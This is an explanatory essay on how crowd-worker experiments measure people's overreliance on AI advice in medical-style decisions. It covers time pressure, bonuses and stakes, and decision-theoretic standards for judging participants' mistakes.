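A real AI's mistakes have causes, such as a blurred image or a rare disease, that may also mislead the doctor, whereas Swaroop and colleagues' simulated AI made mistakes at random. Suppose a person and an AI are each right on 70% of cases. At least one of them is right on 91% of cases (1 − 0.3 × 0.3) if their mistakes are unrelated, but on only 70% if they make the same mistakes. A simulated AI with random errors may therefore give people more opportunities to correct it than a real one would. Lai and colleagues note that researchers who simulate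 an AI have full control over its behaviour but find it hard to imitate the complexity of a real model, and that failing to do so weakens their results.

### Assigning conditions and adding time pressure

Swaroop and colleagues randomly assigned each participant to one of four conditions: no AI, AI-first advice, human-first advice, or a mixed condition that randomly used one of the other three for each alien. The no-AI group was half the size of the others because the researchers needed it mainly as a baseline.

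Two on-screen timers created time pressure. One counted down the time left in the participant's "medical shift". The other counted down a suggested 60 seconds for each alien, turning orange with 10 seconds left and red at zero, then continuing into negative numbers. Participants could go over this suggested time. Human-first participants had another 20 seconds to reconsider after they saw the advice.

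In the first experiment, 159 participants each worked four five-minute shifts. The timers were on in alternate shifts, which let the researchers compare each person's shifts with and without timers. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to start with the timers on or off.

With the timers on, AI-first participants averaged 39 seconds per alien instead of 48. Their overreliance rose from 51% to 56%, but this difference could have been chance (p = 0.13). Swaroop and colleagues measured overreliance as the share of wrong or second-best recommendations that participants followed. This is broader than the usual definition because the second-best medicine still worked.

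Comparing the separate shifts suggested that the effects of time pressure carried over into shifts without timers. People who started without timers worked faster in their second shift without timers, after they had worked under time pressure, than in their first. People who started with timers also kept much of their hurried behaviour when the timers were off. The average for shifts without timers therefore included many people who were still hurrying, which made the effect of time pressure look smaller than it was.

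Swaroop and colleagues attribute this to a lasting effect of time pressure. Practice probably contributed too, since participants had been solving the same kind of puzzle for ten minutes by the start of their third shift, and the experiment can't easily separate the two effects. Either way, this is a form of spillover. It was much easier to fix online than it would have been in a hospital, because the researchers could recruit more people and run the experiment again.

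### What time pressure did in the second experiment

In the second experiment, each of the 316 participants worked one 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or without them. Combined with the four types of assistance, this made eight groups. The table gives the average results Swaroop and colleagues report, first without timers and then with them.

| Condition | Accuracy score | Seconds per alien | Overreliance |
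|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 0.66 → 0.51 | 86 → 44 | – |
| AI-first | 0.77 → 0.74 | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| Human-first | 0.79 → 0.76 | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
| Mixed | 0.73 → 0.73 | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

Without timers, the three groups with AI did not differ reliably in accuracy, speed or overreliance. Under time pressure, the AI-first group became faster than the other two and overrelied more. Its rise in overreliance from 41% to 59% was also clear when the researchers compared it with an AI-first group that had never experienced time pressure in the task (p = 0.008).

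Overreliance rose by 18 percentage points, but the accuracy score fell by only 0.03. The AI's advice was wrong or second-best on only 40% of aliens, so the rise affected about 7% of all decisions. Following second-best advice lowered the score for that decision by at most half a point. If the extra overreliance was split evenly between second-best and wrong advice, it could have lowered the overall score by at most about 0.05. A researcher who measured only accuracy would have missed the increase in overreliance.

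Swaroop and colleagues conclude that AI-first advice gave the better balance of accuracy and speed under time pressure. At the average speeds, an AI-first participant would treat about 29 aliens in 20 minutes and a human-first participant about 22. The AI-first participant would earn roughly 22 points but also lose about 8 to wrong and second-best medicines, while the human-first participant would earn roughly 17 and lose about 5. If patients can safely wait, the slower method may be better, because it causes less harm. The experiment can't settle which method is preferable in an emergency room, because that depends on how much delays and mistakes harm patients, which can't be measured with fictional aliens.

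Giving every participant several kinds of assistance saves on recruitment, but it may change the behaviour the researcher wants to measure. Without timers, participants in the mixed condition, who saw AI-first advice on only some aliens, overrelied on it more than participants who saw it on every alien. This "scarcity effect" did not appear under time pressure, when overreliance on AI-first advice was already high.

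### Scoring the decisions

Team accuracy is the proportion of decisions that people get right with the AI's help. It depends on the AI's own accuracy, a, and on how well people do when its advice is right and when it is wrong:

team accuracy = a × P(correct when AI is right) + (1 − a) × P(correct when AI is wrong)

P stands for probability. The formula applies when every answer is either right or wrong, so the alien study would need another term for its half points.

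Suppose that two groups each decide 100 cases with an AI that is right on 80 of them. The first group follows the AI almost all the time. It gets 76 of those 80 cases right, but only 4 of the 20 on which the AI is wrong. The second group is more sceptical, and gets 66 of the 80 and 14 of the 20 right. Both groups have a team accuracy of 80%:

- First group: 0.8 × 0.95 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.80
- Second group: 0.8 × 0.825 + 0.2 × 0.70 = 0.80

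The two groups need opposite kinds of help. The first group's main problem is overreliance, since it makes the wrong decision in 80% of the cases where the AI's advice is wrong. The second group gets more cases wrong through underreliance (14) than through overreliance (6). A warning to check the AI's advice might therefore improve the first group's decisions and make the second group's worse.

The tie also depends on the AI's accuracy. If the AI were right on only 60% of cases and people did not change how they used it, the first group would fall to 65% and the second to about 78%. If the AI were right on 95% of cases, the first group would do better than the second, at about 91% against 82%. Researchers who simulate an AI choose its accuracy, so they can partly determine which group or design performs better.

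The food experiment shows how this can happen with real participants. Buçinca and colleagues gave the AI's recommendations with one of two kinds of explanation, photographs of similar meals or a list of the ingredients the AI had recognised. When the AI was right, participants were right about equally often with the photographs (78%) and the ingredients (81%). When it was wrong, they were right 63% of the time with the photographs and only 48% with the ingredients.

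At the AI's accuracy of 75%, the formula gives about 74% for the photographs and 73% for the ingredients. If the AI were right more than about 83% of the time, the ingredients would be slightly ahead on the same figures. The difference of three percentage points when the AI was right was not statistically significant, so this calculation is not a good enough reason to choose either design. But it does show why researchers should report the two probabilities separately, so that readers can work out what they would imply for a more accurate AI, as long as people would use it in the same way.

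### Complementarity

A hospital also needs to know whether the doctor and the AI should work together. Complementarity means that the team is more accurate than either the human or the AI alone. If the human scores 70% alone, the AI 85% alone and the team 80%, the AI has helped the human, but the team is less accurate than the AI would be without the human.

To test for complementarity, researchers need a group that works without AI and a measure of the AI's accuracy on its own. In Buçinca and colleagues' study, AI advice with explanations raised participants' accuracy from 46% to 74%, but the AI alone was right 75% of the time. The gap was larger in Liu and colleagues' X-ray study, where participants got 79.1% right even with the better examples, while the AI models classified more than 95% of the images correctly.

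Results were more encouraging in the second experiment with the alien task, where every group with AI had a higher average score than both the AI alone (0.70) and the matching group without AI. Swaroop and colleagues then split the participants who had AI in half by how much they overrelied on it. The half that overrelied less achieved complementarity with every type of assistance, with and without timers, but the other half did not.

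This comparison favours the half that relied less on the AI. People who follow bad advice less often will score higher almost by definition, and they may also be better at the puzzles. The participants without AI had received no advice, so the researchers could not divide them by reliance and instead compared the stronger half of one group with the whole of the other. To deal with part of the problem, Swaroop and colleagues divided people by their behaviour in the first half of the shift and measured accuracy in the second. The results were nearly the same, which shows that the tendency to overrely was stable over 20 minutes but doesn't rule out a difference in skill.

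If the tendency to overrely is also stable over longer periods, an AI system could adapt its advice to the user. In an exploratory analysis of the mixed group under time pressure, people who overrelied more scored 55% on hard puzzles with AI-first advice and 70% with human-first advice. The others did about equally well with both and were faster with AI-first advice. Swaroop and colleagues also tried to predict overreliance from personality questionnaires but found no significant relationship, so a system would probably have to estimate a user's tendency from her behavior on the task.

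### What the alien task leaves out

Swaroop and colleagues consider it a key limitation that their puzzles required no prior knowledge, unlike many real decisions. They also note that the AI's reason was easy to check, which may have affected how people used its advice.

The novelty of the task may also have affected the comparison between AI-first and human-first advice. Asking people for their own answer first is meant to make them reason carefully rather than rely on quick intuition. Because the puzzles were new to everyone, participants may already have been reasoning carefully, which would reduce the effect of human-first advice. The effect could be larger for experienced doctors, who recognise many cases at a glance. Swaroop and colleagues mention earlier research suggesting that experts may behave like crowd workers, but say they do not know whether this holds under time pressure.

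The stakes were also low, and the time pressure came only from a clock. Swaroop and colleagues expect other kinds of pressure, such as social pressure, to affect how people use AI. Their results are good evidence that a clock can make people check advice less when checking takes effort. It is much less certain that overreliance would rise by anywhere near 18 percentage points among emergency doctors.

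### What a study costs

Short online studies can be cheap. Liu and colleagues spent $221.67 on the X-ray experiment in which 296 Prolific recruits made decisions with the AI's examples, or about 75 cents per recruit and 88 cents for each of the 252 who passed all the checks. The median participant took 3 minutes and 40 seconds. The researchers spent another $80 collecting the similarity judgements used to train and test the AI.

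Longer tasks cost more. Swaroop and colleagues paid $7 to participants who passed the practice questions and $2 to those who failed, with a $3 bonus for the best performer in each condition. At these rates, participant payments for the second alien experiment would have totaled about $2,500, before any platform fees. The median participant took 37 minutes, so the experiment used about 200 hours of people's time, and a hospital would find it hard to release its emergency doctors for that long.

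These figures don't include the researchers' own work, such as writing the puzzles, building the website and running pilot studies. Much of that work is the same however many people take part, so adding participants to an existing online study is cheap. When their first experiment gave unclear results, Swaroop and colleagues were therefore able to run a second one with twice as many people.

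## Can bonuses and stories reproduce high stakes?

Online studies are cheap partly because wrong answers harm nobody. Researchers may get participants to try harder by paying a bonus for correct answers or telling a story in which mistakes have grave consequences. But most bonuses don't reflect who a doctor's mistake would harm or which kind of mistake would be worse.

### What is at stake for a doctor

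A crowd worker who gets a question wrong loses a little of her own money, but when a radiologist misses a tumour, the patient bears most of the harm. The radiologist may also have to explain the mistake to colleagues or defend it in court. According to *Understanding the Impact of Physicians' Legal Considerations on XAI Systems* (2025), physicians are known to change their behaviour in response to perceived legal risks. They also have to make decisions that an AI may not recommend, such as giving a drug for an unapproved use when other treatments have failed.

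Liability could push a doctor towards or away from following the software's advice. Following it might give her a defence if the patient comes to harm, but might also count against her if she had good reason to doubt it. A bonus is much simpler because it rewards whichever answer the researcher has marked as correct.

A doctor's mistakes also differ in severity. A false alarm in breast screening leads to more tests and some anxious weeks, while a missed cancer may kill the patient. With a bonus for accuracy, a participant loses the same amount of money for either mistake.

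### The Blockies experiment

*Higher Stakes, Healthier Trust* (Johnson, 2025) combined a bonus with a story in its experiment on Blockies, which are creatures made of blocks. Participants looked at X-rays of Blockies and decided which had an invented bone disease, "OCDegen". A Blocky was sick if it had at least two of four symptoms: a strongly bent spine, misshapen main bones, a marked difference in shape between its two sets of bones, and outstretched arms. The rule is easy to learn but harder to apply, because healthy Blockies also have somewhat bent spines, so participants have to judge how much bend is too much.

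The food and alien experiments used simulated AIs, but Johnson trained a real image classifier on 40,000 Blockies. It was right on about 90% of new images of the same kind. For the experiment, Johnson put the creatures in more extreme positions than those in the training images, which reduced the classifier's accuracy to 69%. A hospital's AI can fail in the same way on patients unlike those in its training data.

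The high-stakes group read that OCDegen was life-threatening and that its treatment was invasive, costly and very distressing for a Blocky with a wrong diagnosis. The low-stakes group read that the disease was mild and the treatment simple. Everyone received £5 for taking part and could earn a bonus of up to £4.50 in the high-stakes group or £1.50 in the low-stakes group. The high-stakes group also saw repeated on-screen reminders of the bonus and the consequences of a mistake. The alien task also cast participants as medics, but Johnson varied the story, so the story's effect could in principle show up in the results.

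After a tutorial and a practice session, participants diagnosed 40 X-rays alone. They then diagnosed the same 40 with the AI's recommendations, in a different order. People in pilot studies had not noticed the repetition. Johnson recruited 60 people on Prolific, rejected seven who finished in under 20 minutes, and lost one person's data to a fault. This left 28 people in the high-stakes group and 24 in the low-stakes group.

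Johnson had predicted that higher stakes would make people more accurate and better at rejecting wrong advice. The AI raised accuracy in both groups, but the high-stakes group was no more accurate than the other. When they had the AI's advice, people in the high-stakes group took longer over each decision than people in the other group, and they followed wrong advice more often.

### Did participants feel that more was at stake?

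Johnson interprets the extra time as a sign that the high-stakes group cared more about accuracy and worked harder. If so, higher stakes led people to overrely on the AI even though they tried harder. This would be worrying if it were also true of doctors, since hospitals use AI for the decisions that matter most.

The participants' ratings don't support the first step. Both groups gave a median rating of 5.00 when asked how important it was to make accurate diagnoses (p = 0.69). If 5 was the top of the scale, as it was on some of the study's other questionnaires, people in the high-stakes group couldn't have given a higher rating, so the question may have missed a difference. Even in that case, the ratings wouldn't show that the story and bonus worked.

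The story and the promised bonus were in place from the start, yet the groups took equally long when they diagnosed the X-rays on their own. People who felt that more was at stake should have slowed down in that round too.

The groups also had different targets. The high-stakes bonus began at 75% accuracy and reached its maximum above 90%, while the low-stakes bonus began above 60% and reached its maximum at 75%. The AI was right on 70% of the images, so someone who copied every recommendation would have earned part of the bonus in the low-stakes group and none of it in the high-stakes group. The high-stakes group copied the AI more, even though it had a stronger financial reason not to.

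This could mean that people didn't think about the payments in much detail, or that the harder target led them to use the AI. A participant who thought she was getting about 65% right on her own would already have earned something in the low-stakes group, but in the high-stakes group she would have needed help to earn anything. Since the groups differed in the story, the size of the bonus, the target and the reminders, the experiment can't show which of these mattered.

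The sample of 52 people was also small, as Johnson acknowledges. The reported effect size for following wrong advice is r = 0.27. On the usual definition of r, this corresponds to a p-value of almost exactly 0.05, so one or two different participants could have changed whether the result was significant. The difference in decision time was 0.44 standard deviations, which gives a t statistic of about 1.6, below the 2.0 or so that a two-sided test normally requires. Johnson registered the main hypotheses in advance, which guards against picking out a lucky result afterwards, but the result on wrong advice went against the registered prediction and needs a larger study to confirm it.

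### Higher pay in a maze task

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) found in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that higher rewards reduced overreliance. They argue that overreliance results partly from people weighing the effort of checking an AI against what they stand to gain from a right answer. If so, paying more for right answers should make people check more.

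In the experiment that tested this prediction, 114 Prolific participants had to identify the true exit of large mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an answer. Half the participants also saw its proposed route highlighted on the maze, and when the AI was wrong, this route went through a wall. Everyone did half of the mazes for a bonus of $0.01 per correct answer and the other half for $0.50, in random order.

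People followed wrong suggestions less often when a right answer paid fifty times as much. The estimated difference was 0.93, with a 95% credible interval (the range that probably contains the true value, given the model) from 0.41 to 1.46. The estimate appears to be in log-odds, in which case the higher pay would cut a 50% rate of overreliance to about 28%. Highlighting the route, which made the advice easier to check, had a larger effect, at 2.47 on the same scale.

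The two experiments differ in several ways that could explain their conflicting results. One is whether extra effort helps participants check the AI's answer. Tracing the route through a maze shows for certain whether the AI is right, but staring at a Blocky's spine for another ten seconds may not help. Higher stakes can reduce overreliance by making people check more only if checking helps them judge the answer, and a doctor's cases are probably more like the Blockies in this respect.

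The contrast in pay was also much easier to notice in the maze task. Vasconcelos and colleagues gave each person both rates because earlier research had found that people judge a sum of money against a reference point. Johnson's participants saw only one bonus, so those offered £4.50 could not compare it with £1.50. Hospital work is closer to Johnson's design, since few doctors alternate between trivial and life-or-death cases within half an hour, though some emergency doctors might.

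Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that high-stakes work may discourage people from relying on AI, but caution that their findings may not extend to tasks where mistakes have serious consequences, because the prospect of a loss could affect people differently from the prospect of a bonus. They also expect practitioners in fields such as medicine to weigh drawbacks and benefits in their own ways. Johnson notes a lack of research on how stakes affect decisions made with AI, citing a user study by Baron, Latham and Varga (2025), *Explainable AI and stakes in medicine*.

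### Bonuses worth a month's income

A bonus of a few pounds may be too small to reproduce high stakes. Economists have similarly debated for decades whether people would stop making well-known reasoning errors if enough money depended on it. Enke, Gneezy and colleagues (2023), in *Cognitive Biases*, tested this with 1,236 students in Nairobi, where they could afford to offer some more than a month's income.

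Each student first answered two questions without a bonus. The researchers then offered either 130 Kenyan shillings (about $1.30) or 13,000 shillings (about $130) for a correct answer to a different kind of question. The larger bonus exceeded the median student's monthly income of 12,000 shillings. The laboratory strictly prohibited deceiving participants, so the students had reason to believe the offer.

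The large bonus made students spend about 40% longer on the questions. The small one made almost no difference compared with no bonus, although the unpaid questions always came first, which makes that comparison less reliable. Many crowd studies offer bonuses closer to the small one. Bonuses of that size may not be enough to change how hard people think, let alone make them feel the stakes a doctor faces.

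The longer thinking times barely improved accuracy. Performance improved significantly in only one of six tasks, the Cognitive Reflection Test, whose questions have a tempting wrong answer. For example, if five nurses need five minutes to measure the blood pressure of five patients, how long would ten nurses need for ten patients? Many people say ten minutes, but the answer is five. A little more thought is often enough to see this, so it makes sense that money helped. Even so, the improvement was only about 0.2 standard deviations.

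In the other five tasks, Enke and colleagues found no significant difference in performance between the small and large bonuses. With the large bonus, error rates still ranged from 40% to 90% across the six tasks. The researchers had asked 68 economists and students with some training in the field to predict the results. On average, they expected performance to improve by 25% when the bonus rose from small to large.

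In one task, students read that 1% of women screened by mammography at age 40 have breast cancer, that 80% of those with cancer test positive, and that 9.6% of those without it also do. They then had to give the probability that a woman with a positive result has cancer. In a group of 10,000 women, 80 would have cancer and test positive, and about 950 would test positive without having it, so the answer is 80 out of 1,030, or 7.8%. People usually give a much higher figure because they give too little weight to how rare the disease is. Paying someone more won't teach them how to combine the three numbers if they don't already know.

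The anchoring task is the closest to AI-first advice. Students generated an arbitrary number from their phone number and year of birth, said whether the answer to a factual question was above or below it, and then gave their own estimate. Their estimates were pulled towards the number, and the large bonus did not significantly reduce this effect. Unlike the arbitrary number, an AI's advice carries information, so moving towards it is often sensible. But the result makes it less likely that higher stakes alone would stop doctors from being swayed by what they see first.

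These experiments suggest that low pay distorts some findings less than it seems to. Mistakes that come from not knowing how to solve a problem may persist even when the stakes are much higher. Mistakes that come from not bothering to check are more likely to decrease as stakes rise, so a study with low pay may exaggerate them. However, Enke and colleagues' students were playing for their own money, and no patient's health depended on their answers.

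### How costs change the correct answer

Stakes also affect which answer is right. Suppose a doctor thinks that a patient has a disease with probability p. Let C_FP be the cost of a false alarm (a "false positive") and C_FN the cost of a miss (a "false negative"), and let correct decisions cost nothing. If she calls the patient diseased, the expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. If she calls the patient healthy, it is p × C_FN. Calling disease is the cheaper choice when:

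p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

A bonus that pays the same for every correct answer makes a miss and a false alarm equally bad, so the threshold is 0.5. If a miss is 19 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 19), or 0.05.

If 100 patients each have a 0.2 probability of disease, about 20 of them will be ill. The table shows the total loss from treating all 100 alike, where each false alarm counts as 1.

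| Decision | Mistakes | Cost if both errors are equal | Cost if a miss is 19 times as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call all healthy | 20 misses | 20 | 380 |
| Call all diseased | 80 false alarms | 80 | 80 |

If patients have a 20% chance of disease, a participant paid a bonus for accuracy should call them healthy, and will be right 80% of the time. A doctor should call the same patients diseased if missing a disease does much more harm than a false alarm, even though she will be wrong 80% of the time. Neither is making an error of judgement, because they agree about the probability and differ only in the consequences of a mistake.

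The threshold depends on how bad one kind of error is relative to the other, not on how bad both are. Raising the bonus from $0.01 to $0.50 per maze gives people more reason to check, but doesn't change how sure they should be before choosing an answer. Enke and colleagues' mammography patient has a 7.8% chance of cancer, which falls between the two thresholds. Participants paid for accuracy should dismiss her result, while a doctor with a threshold of 5% should order more tests. Someone who wrongly put her chance at 80% would also order the tests, so the same bias can lead to a bad decision at one threshold and a good one at the other.

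This creates a problem for measures of overreliance. Suppose the AI calls all 100 patients in the example diseased, though only 20 are, and the doctor agrees because missing a sick patient would be much worse than a false alarm. She has followed wrong advice 80 times, which is overreliance by the usual definition. Yet given those stakes and the information she has, agreeing is the best she can do.

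It may also have affected Johnson's results. A participant who took the life-threatening disease seriously might have called doubtful Blockies sick to be safe. She would then have followed the AI's wrong "sick" answers more often and its wrong "healthy" answers less often. Johnson's measure combines the two, so the effect on the total would depend on how many of the AI's 12 mistakes were of each kind. The story also made a wrong diagnosis of disease sound terrible, so it's unclear which error she should have tried harder to avoid. The bonus rewarded only accuracy, so participants who acted on the story could have lost money.

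### Designing better incentives

Most researchers write little about how they choose incentives. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 papers in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 83 mentioned a base payment and 52 a bonus, but they rarely explained how the researchers chose the amounts. In 36 papers, the researchers stated a purpose for the incentives, usually to make the experiment more realistic. Only 12 papers discussed how the incentives might have affected the results.

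The few experiments that deliberately varied pay had different but compatible results. Alongside Vasconcelos and colleagues' result, Kaur and colleagues cite an experiment in which the amount at stake did not affect lay people's trust in a model. Both results can hold because people can check an AI's answers more often without changing their opinion of it.

Kaur and colleagues recommend that researchers first decide what behaviour they want to encourage, then choose a fair base rate, design the bonus, ask participants what they thought of it, and consider how it may have affected the findings. The advice is sensible but general, and it leaves the hardest decisions about the bonus to the researcher.

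Bonuses can easily go wrong. For example, Kaur and colleagues suggest discouraging blind reliance by rewarding participants for being right when the AI is wrong. In a task with two possible answers, a participant could then earn the full bonus by rejecting every recommendation. They mention that rewarding appropriate reliance directly might influence behaviour, and this bonus almost certainly would.

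Bonuses with a cut-off have a different drawback. One study in the review paid $5 to anyone with an accuracy above 65%. Someone who is sure of passing 65%, or has given up on it, has no financial reason to think about the next case. Enke and colleagues avoided this by picking one of each student's two bonus questions at random and paying for that one. Either question could count, and the researchers only had to pay for half of them.

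Some researchers use penalties to make the stakes feel higher. Kaur and colleagues describe a study that paid 5 cents for a correct prediction and deducted 2 cents for a wrong one. This may make people more careful, since people tend to dislike losses more than they like equal gains. But any mistake leaves the participant 7 cents worse off than a right answer would, so the threshold is still 0.5.

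An experiment can reproduce a doctor's threshold only if the penalty depends on the type of mistake. A researcher could give each participant £5 at the start and deduct 2p for a false alarm and 38p for a miss. For a patient with a 0.2 probability of disease, answering "healthy" would then lose 7.6p on average, and answering "diseased" only 1.6p. Participants would need a practice question to show they understood the rule, and the researcher would have to justify the 19-to-1 ratio by asking clinicians or patients how they compare the two harms. Large penalties may also put people off taking part, as Kaur and colleagues warn.

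Bonuses and stories don't make a participant responsible for another person. Researchers could come a little closer to that responsibility by having mistakes reduce a donation to a medical charity instead of the participant's own pay, though a smaller donation is still much less serious than a patient's death.

Johnson's question about the story and the bonus is easier to answer. A researcher could randomly assign people to receive the large bonus, the serious story, both or neither, with the same accuracy target for everyone. Detecting a difference of 0.44 standard deviations with 80% power takes about 81 people on each side of a comparison. The same 162 people can be used for both comparisons, because half would have the large bonus and half would have the serious story. Johnson paid every participant £5 plus the full £4.50 bonus, after telling them that the stated bonus rules had been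 a deception. At that rate, the larger experiment would cost about £1,540 before platform fees.

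## What can make a crowd study mislead even before it is applied to doctors?

A crowd study can mislead even when its bonus is well designed. Participants may be answering a different question from the one the researcher cares about, or may lack the information to answer it well. Some may not read the questions at all, and others may paste them into a chatbot. These faults would make a study misleading even if it were about a decision that crowd workers make for themselves, such as what to eat.

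### Predicting the AI's answer instead of deciding

Buçinca and colleagues ran their food experiment in two versions to test whether a prediction task would give the same results as a decision task. Both versions used the same plates and a simulated AI with 75% accuracy. In the decision task, participants judged the fat content themselves. In the prediction task, the researchers told them the true fat content and asked what the AI would decide.

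Both versions also used the same two kinds of explanation, photographs of similar meals and a list of ingredients. Participants had to draw their own conclusion from the photographs, whereas the list gave them a general rule to apply. Either kind could reveal why the AI was wrong, as when the list included avocados and bacon but the plate held apples and beets. Participants who received explanations saw one kind for 12 plates and the other for the remaining 12.

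After exclusions, 183 people completed the prediction task and 102 completed the decision task. Of those 102, 65 received advice with explanations, 19 received advice alone, and 18 worked without AI. The table compares the 183 with the 65.

| Result | Prediction task | Decision task |
|---|---|---|
| Preferred the photographs | 62% | 37% |
| Trusted the AI with photographs more | 58% | 35% |
| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with photographs | 40% | 63% |
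| Correct when the AI made a mistake, with ingredients | 41% | 48% |

After predicting the AI's answers, 62% of people preferred the photographs, but 63% preferred the ingredients after making their own decisions. Although the second majority was borderline significant on its own (p = 0.05), a drop in preference for the photographs from 62% to 37% would very rarely happen by chance in samples of this size. Buçinca and colleagues repeated both experiments with almost the same set-up and obtained the same main results.

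They suspect that effort caused the reversal. To do the prediction task properly, participants had to study the explanations, and they rated the ingredients as more mentally demanding, so they preferred the easier photographs. In the decision task, they could skip a demanding explanation and accept the advice. A list of ingredients may also have made the AI look more competent. This account is plausible, but the study did not measure how closely people read the explanations.

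The two tasks also differed in smaller ways. The explanations in the decision task stated the AI's recommendation, and the researchers recruited different people for each task, paying $5 for the decision task and $2 for the prediction task. These differences seem unlikely to reverse a preference, but they mean the question was not the only thing that changed.

A prediction task would have misled a designer who wanted to know which explanations people would like in use. It would have been less harmful to a designer who wanted to reduce overreliance, because people doing that task preferred the photographs, which did more to help people reject wrong advice in the decision task. People doing the decision task preferred the ingredients and trusted them more, but did worse with them. Trust ratings were therefore misleading even when participants did the right task.

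Participants predicted the AI's answer correctly 64% of the time with either kind of explanation, so the prediction scores did not help in choosing between them. Someone who ignored the explanations and always gave the true answer would have matched the AI about 75% of the time, so it is doubtful that either kind taught people much about how the AI worked.

### How firm the food results are

The finding on wrong advice comes from comparing the same person's decisions across different kinds of explanation, which removes differences in general skill. It still uses few observations, since each of the 65 participants saw only three wrong recommendations with each kind of explanation, for a total of 195 decisions per kind.

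The comparison with the smaller groups is weaker. People who received advice without explanations got 68% of the questions right, against 74% for those who also received explanations (p = 0.02). But the group without explanations had only 19 people, and the reported statistics imply that the researchers treated all 2,016 answers from the two groups as independent. If answers from the same person had a correlation of 0.05, the design effect would be 2.15 and the p-value would rise to about 0.12. Having any AI advice raised accuracy from 46% to 72%, a difference large enough to remain statistically significant after this correction.

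Buçinca and colleagues also asked 11 people to do the decision task in person while saying their thoughts aloud. Eight preferred the photographs and ten found them easier to understand, which is closer to the results of the prediction task than to those of the decision task. If these 11 had shared the preferences of the crowd workers in the decision task, there would have been only about a 2% chance of eight or more choosing the photographs. The researchers think that talking made people analyse explanations they would otherwise have skimmed. But the participants were also mostly graduate students in their twenties, working in a laboratory, so the talking may not be the reason. Thinking aloud is a standard way to test software, and it could distort a small study of doctors in the same way.

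Every participant in the two online experiments was a lay person judging ordinary food. The experiments show what can happen when researchers change the task, but provide no evidence about the effect of replacing experts with lay people.

### When is a decision a mistake?

Hullman, Kale and Hartline (2024) argue in *Decision Theoretic Foundations for Experiments Evaluating Human Decisions* that, even in a decision task, researchers can justifiably conclude that people relied on the AI too much only if participants had enough information to work out the best decision, at least in principle.

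Their definition of a decision problem begins with something the participant doesn't know, such as whether a patient is ill. This is the state, θ. The participant sees a signal, v, which might be an X-ray together with an AI's advice. The probability of each combination of signal and state is π(v, θ). A scoring rule, S(a, θ), gives the value of taking action a when the state is θ. A perfectly rational participant would first work out how likely each state is, given what she has seen:

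q(θ) = π(v, θ) / Σ π(v, θ′)

The sum covers every possible state θ′. She would then choose the action with the highest expected score:

expected score of a = Σ q(θ) × S(a, θ)

This second sum also covers every state. Researchers should compare participants' choices with this best choice, rather than with what turned out to be true. Taking an umbrella is a good decision if the forecast makes rain likely enough, even if the day stays dry.

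Suppose, for example, that participants see an AI's verdict on each of 100 patients. They know that the AI is correct for 80% of the ill patients and 80% of the healthy ones, and they can learn nothing more from the images. The best answer still depends on how common the disease is and how harmful each kind of mistake is.

| Patients with the disease | AI's verdict | Chance that the patient is ill | Best answer if both errors cost the same | Best answer if a miss is 19 times as bad |
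|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 in 100 | Ill | 80% | Ill | Ill |
| 50 in 100 | Healthy | 20% | Healthy | Ill |
| 10 in 100 | Ill | 31% | Healthy | Ill |
| 10 in 100 | Healthy | 2.7% | Healthy | Healthy |

Suppose that 10 of the 100 patients are ill, and the researcher scores participants on accuracy without telling them how many patients are ill. A participant who guesses that about half are ill should follow the AI every time. She will get 80 cases right and follow all 20 of the AI's wrong verdicts, so her overreliance will be 100%. If she had known that only 10 were ill, she should have called everyone healthy, and she would have got 90 cases right and followed only 2 of the 20 wrong verdicts. The researcher might conclude that she trusts machines too much, when she reasoned correctly from a wrong guess about how many patients were ill.

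Errors are easier to interpret when participants are given all the facts they need. Hullman and colleagues list four ways in which people can then fall short: they start from the wrong beliefs about how common each state is, misread the signal, combine the two badly, or choose an action that doesn't fit the scoring rule. The mammography question that Enke and colleagues put to students in Nairobi stated every number needed for the answer.

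### How many studies pass the test

Hullman and colleagues applied their test to 46 of the studies in Lai and colleagues' survey. Seven dealt with matters such as perceived fairness or taste in music, where the test does not apply. The other 39 all drew conclusions about flaws in people's decisions, but only 10 (26%) gave participants enough information, 7 of them in every condition and 3 in only some. Another 25 gave too little, and the published papers for the remaining 4 were too vague to tell.

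In 25 of the 39 studies, the researchers also judged answers by a different rule from the one they used to pay people, and at least 14 paid a flat fee. Participants in Buçinca and colleagues' decision task, for instance, all received $5 however many plates they judged correctly. Among the studies that provided enough information, a common fault was to state the AI's accuracy on one set of cases and then show participants cases on which its accuracy was different.

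The studies date from 2018 to 2021, so newer work may do better. The 2023 alien experiments avoid much of the problem, because the rules on the screen identify the best medicine and participants don't need to know how common each illness is.

### Objections to this standard

Hullman and colleagues argue that people do not bring their real goals into an experiment. If a researcher leaves the payoffs vague to mimic real life, where nobody gives a doctor a table of how bad each mistake would be, participants still may not behave as they would outside the study. A voter may go to the polls to feel like a good citizen, but a participant who clicks "vote" in a study is guessing what the researcher wants. Participants will guess differently, and the spread of their guesses shows little about how much people's values differ outside the study.

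Researchers might also expect participants to fill the gaps from their own knowledge. In Hullman and colleagues' example, people decide whether to book flights that an AI has checked for likely delays, and most people know something about which flights run late. But an experiment that depends on this knowledge partly tests whether participants' beliefs match the researcher's dataset. Hullman and colleagues suggest collecting each person's prediction before showing the AI's, which amounts to a human-first design, and then assessing how well that person chooses between the two.

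A third complaint is that hardly anyone calculates probabilities this way. Hullman and colleagues accept this, and use the rational participant only as a fixed point for measuring errors. A study can pass their test and still confuse every participant. For example, a perfect reasoner might learn enough from past cases shown with the correct answers, while real people learn very little. Hullman and colleagues acknowledge that any test for bias also tests whether participants understood the task.

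Much of the crowd research remains valid even if their argument is right. If a researcher randomly assigns people to work with or without AI and the group with AI is more accurate, then the AI improved accuracy, whatever participants knew about the payoffs. Most comparisons between designs remain valid for the same reason. But if their argument is right, the studies do not support the further claim, common in papers on overreliance, that participants' decisions were irrational.

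### Careless and dishonest participants

All of this assumes that participants are trying. In the food experiments, Buçinca and colleagues removed 17 of 200 people from the prediction task and 11 of 113 from the decision task because of their answers to simple questions such as "What color is the sky?"

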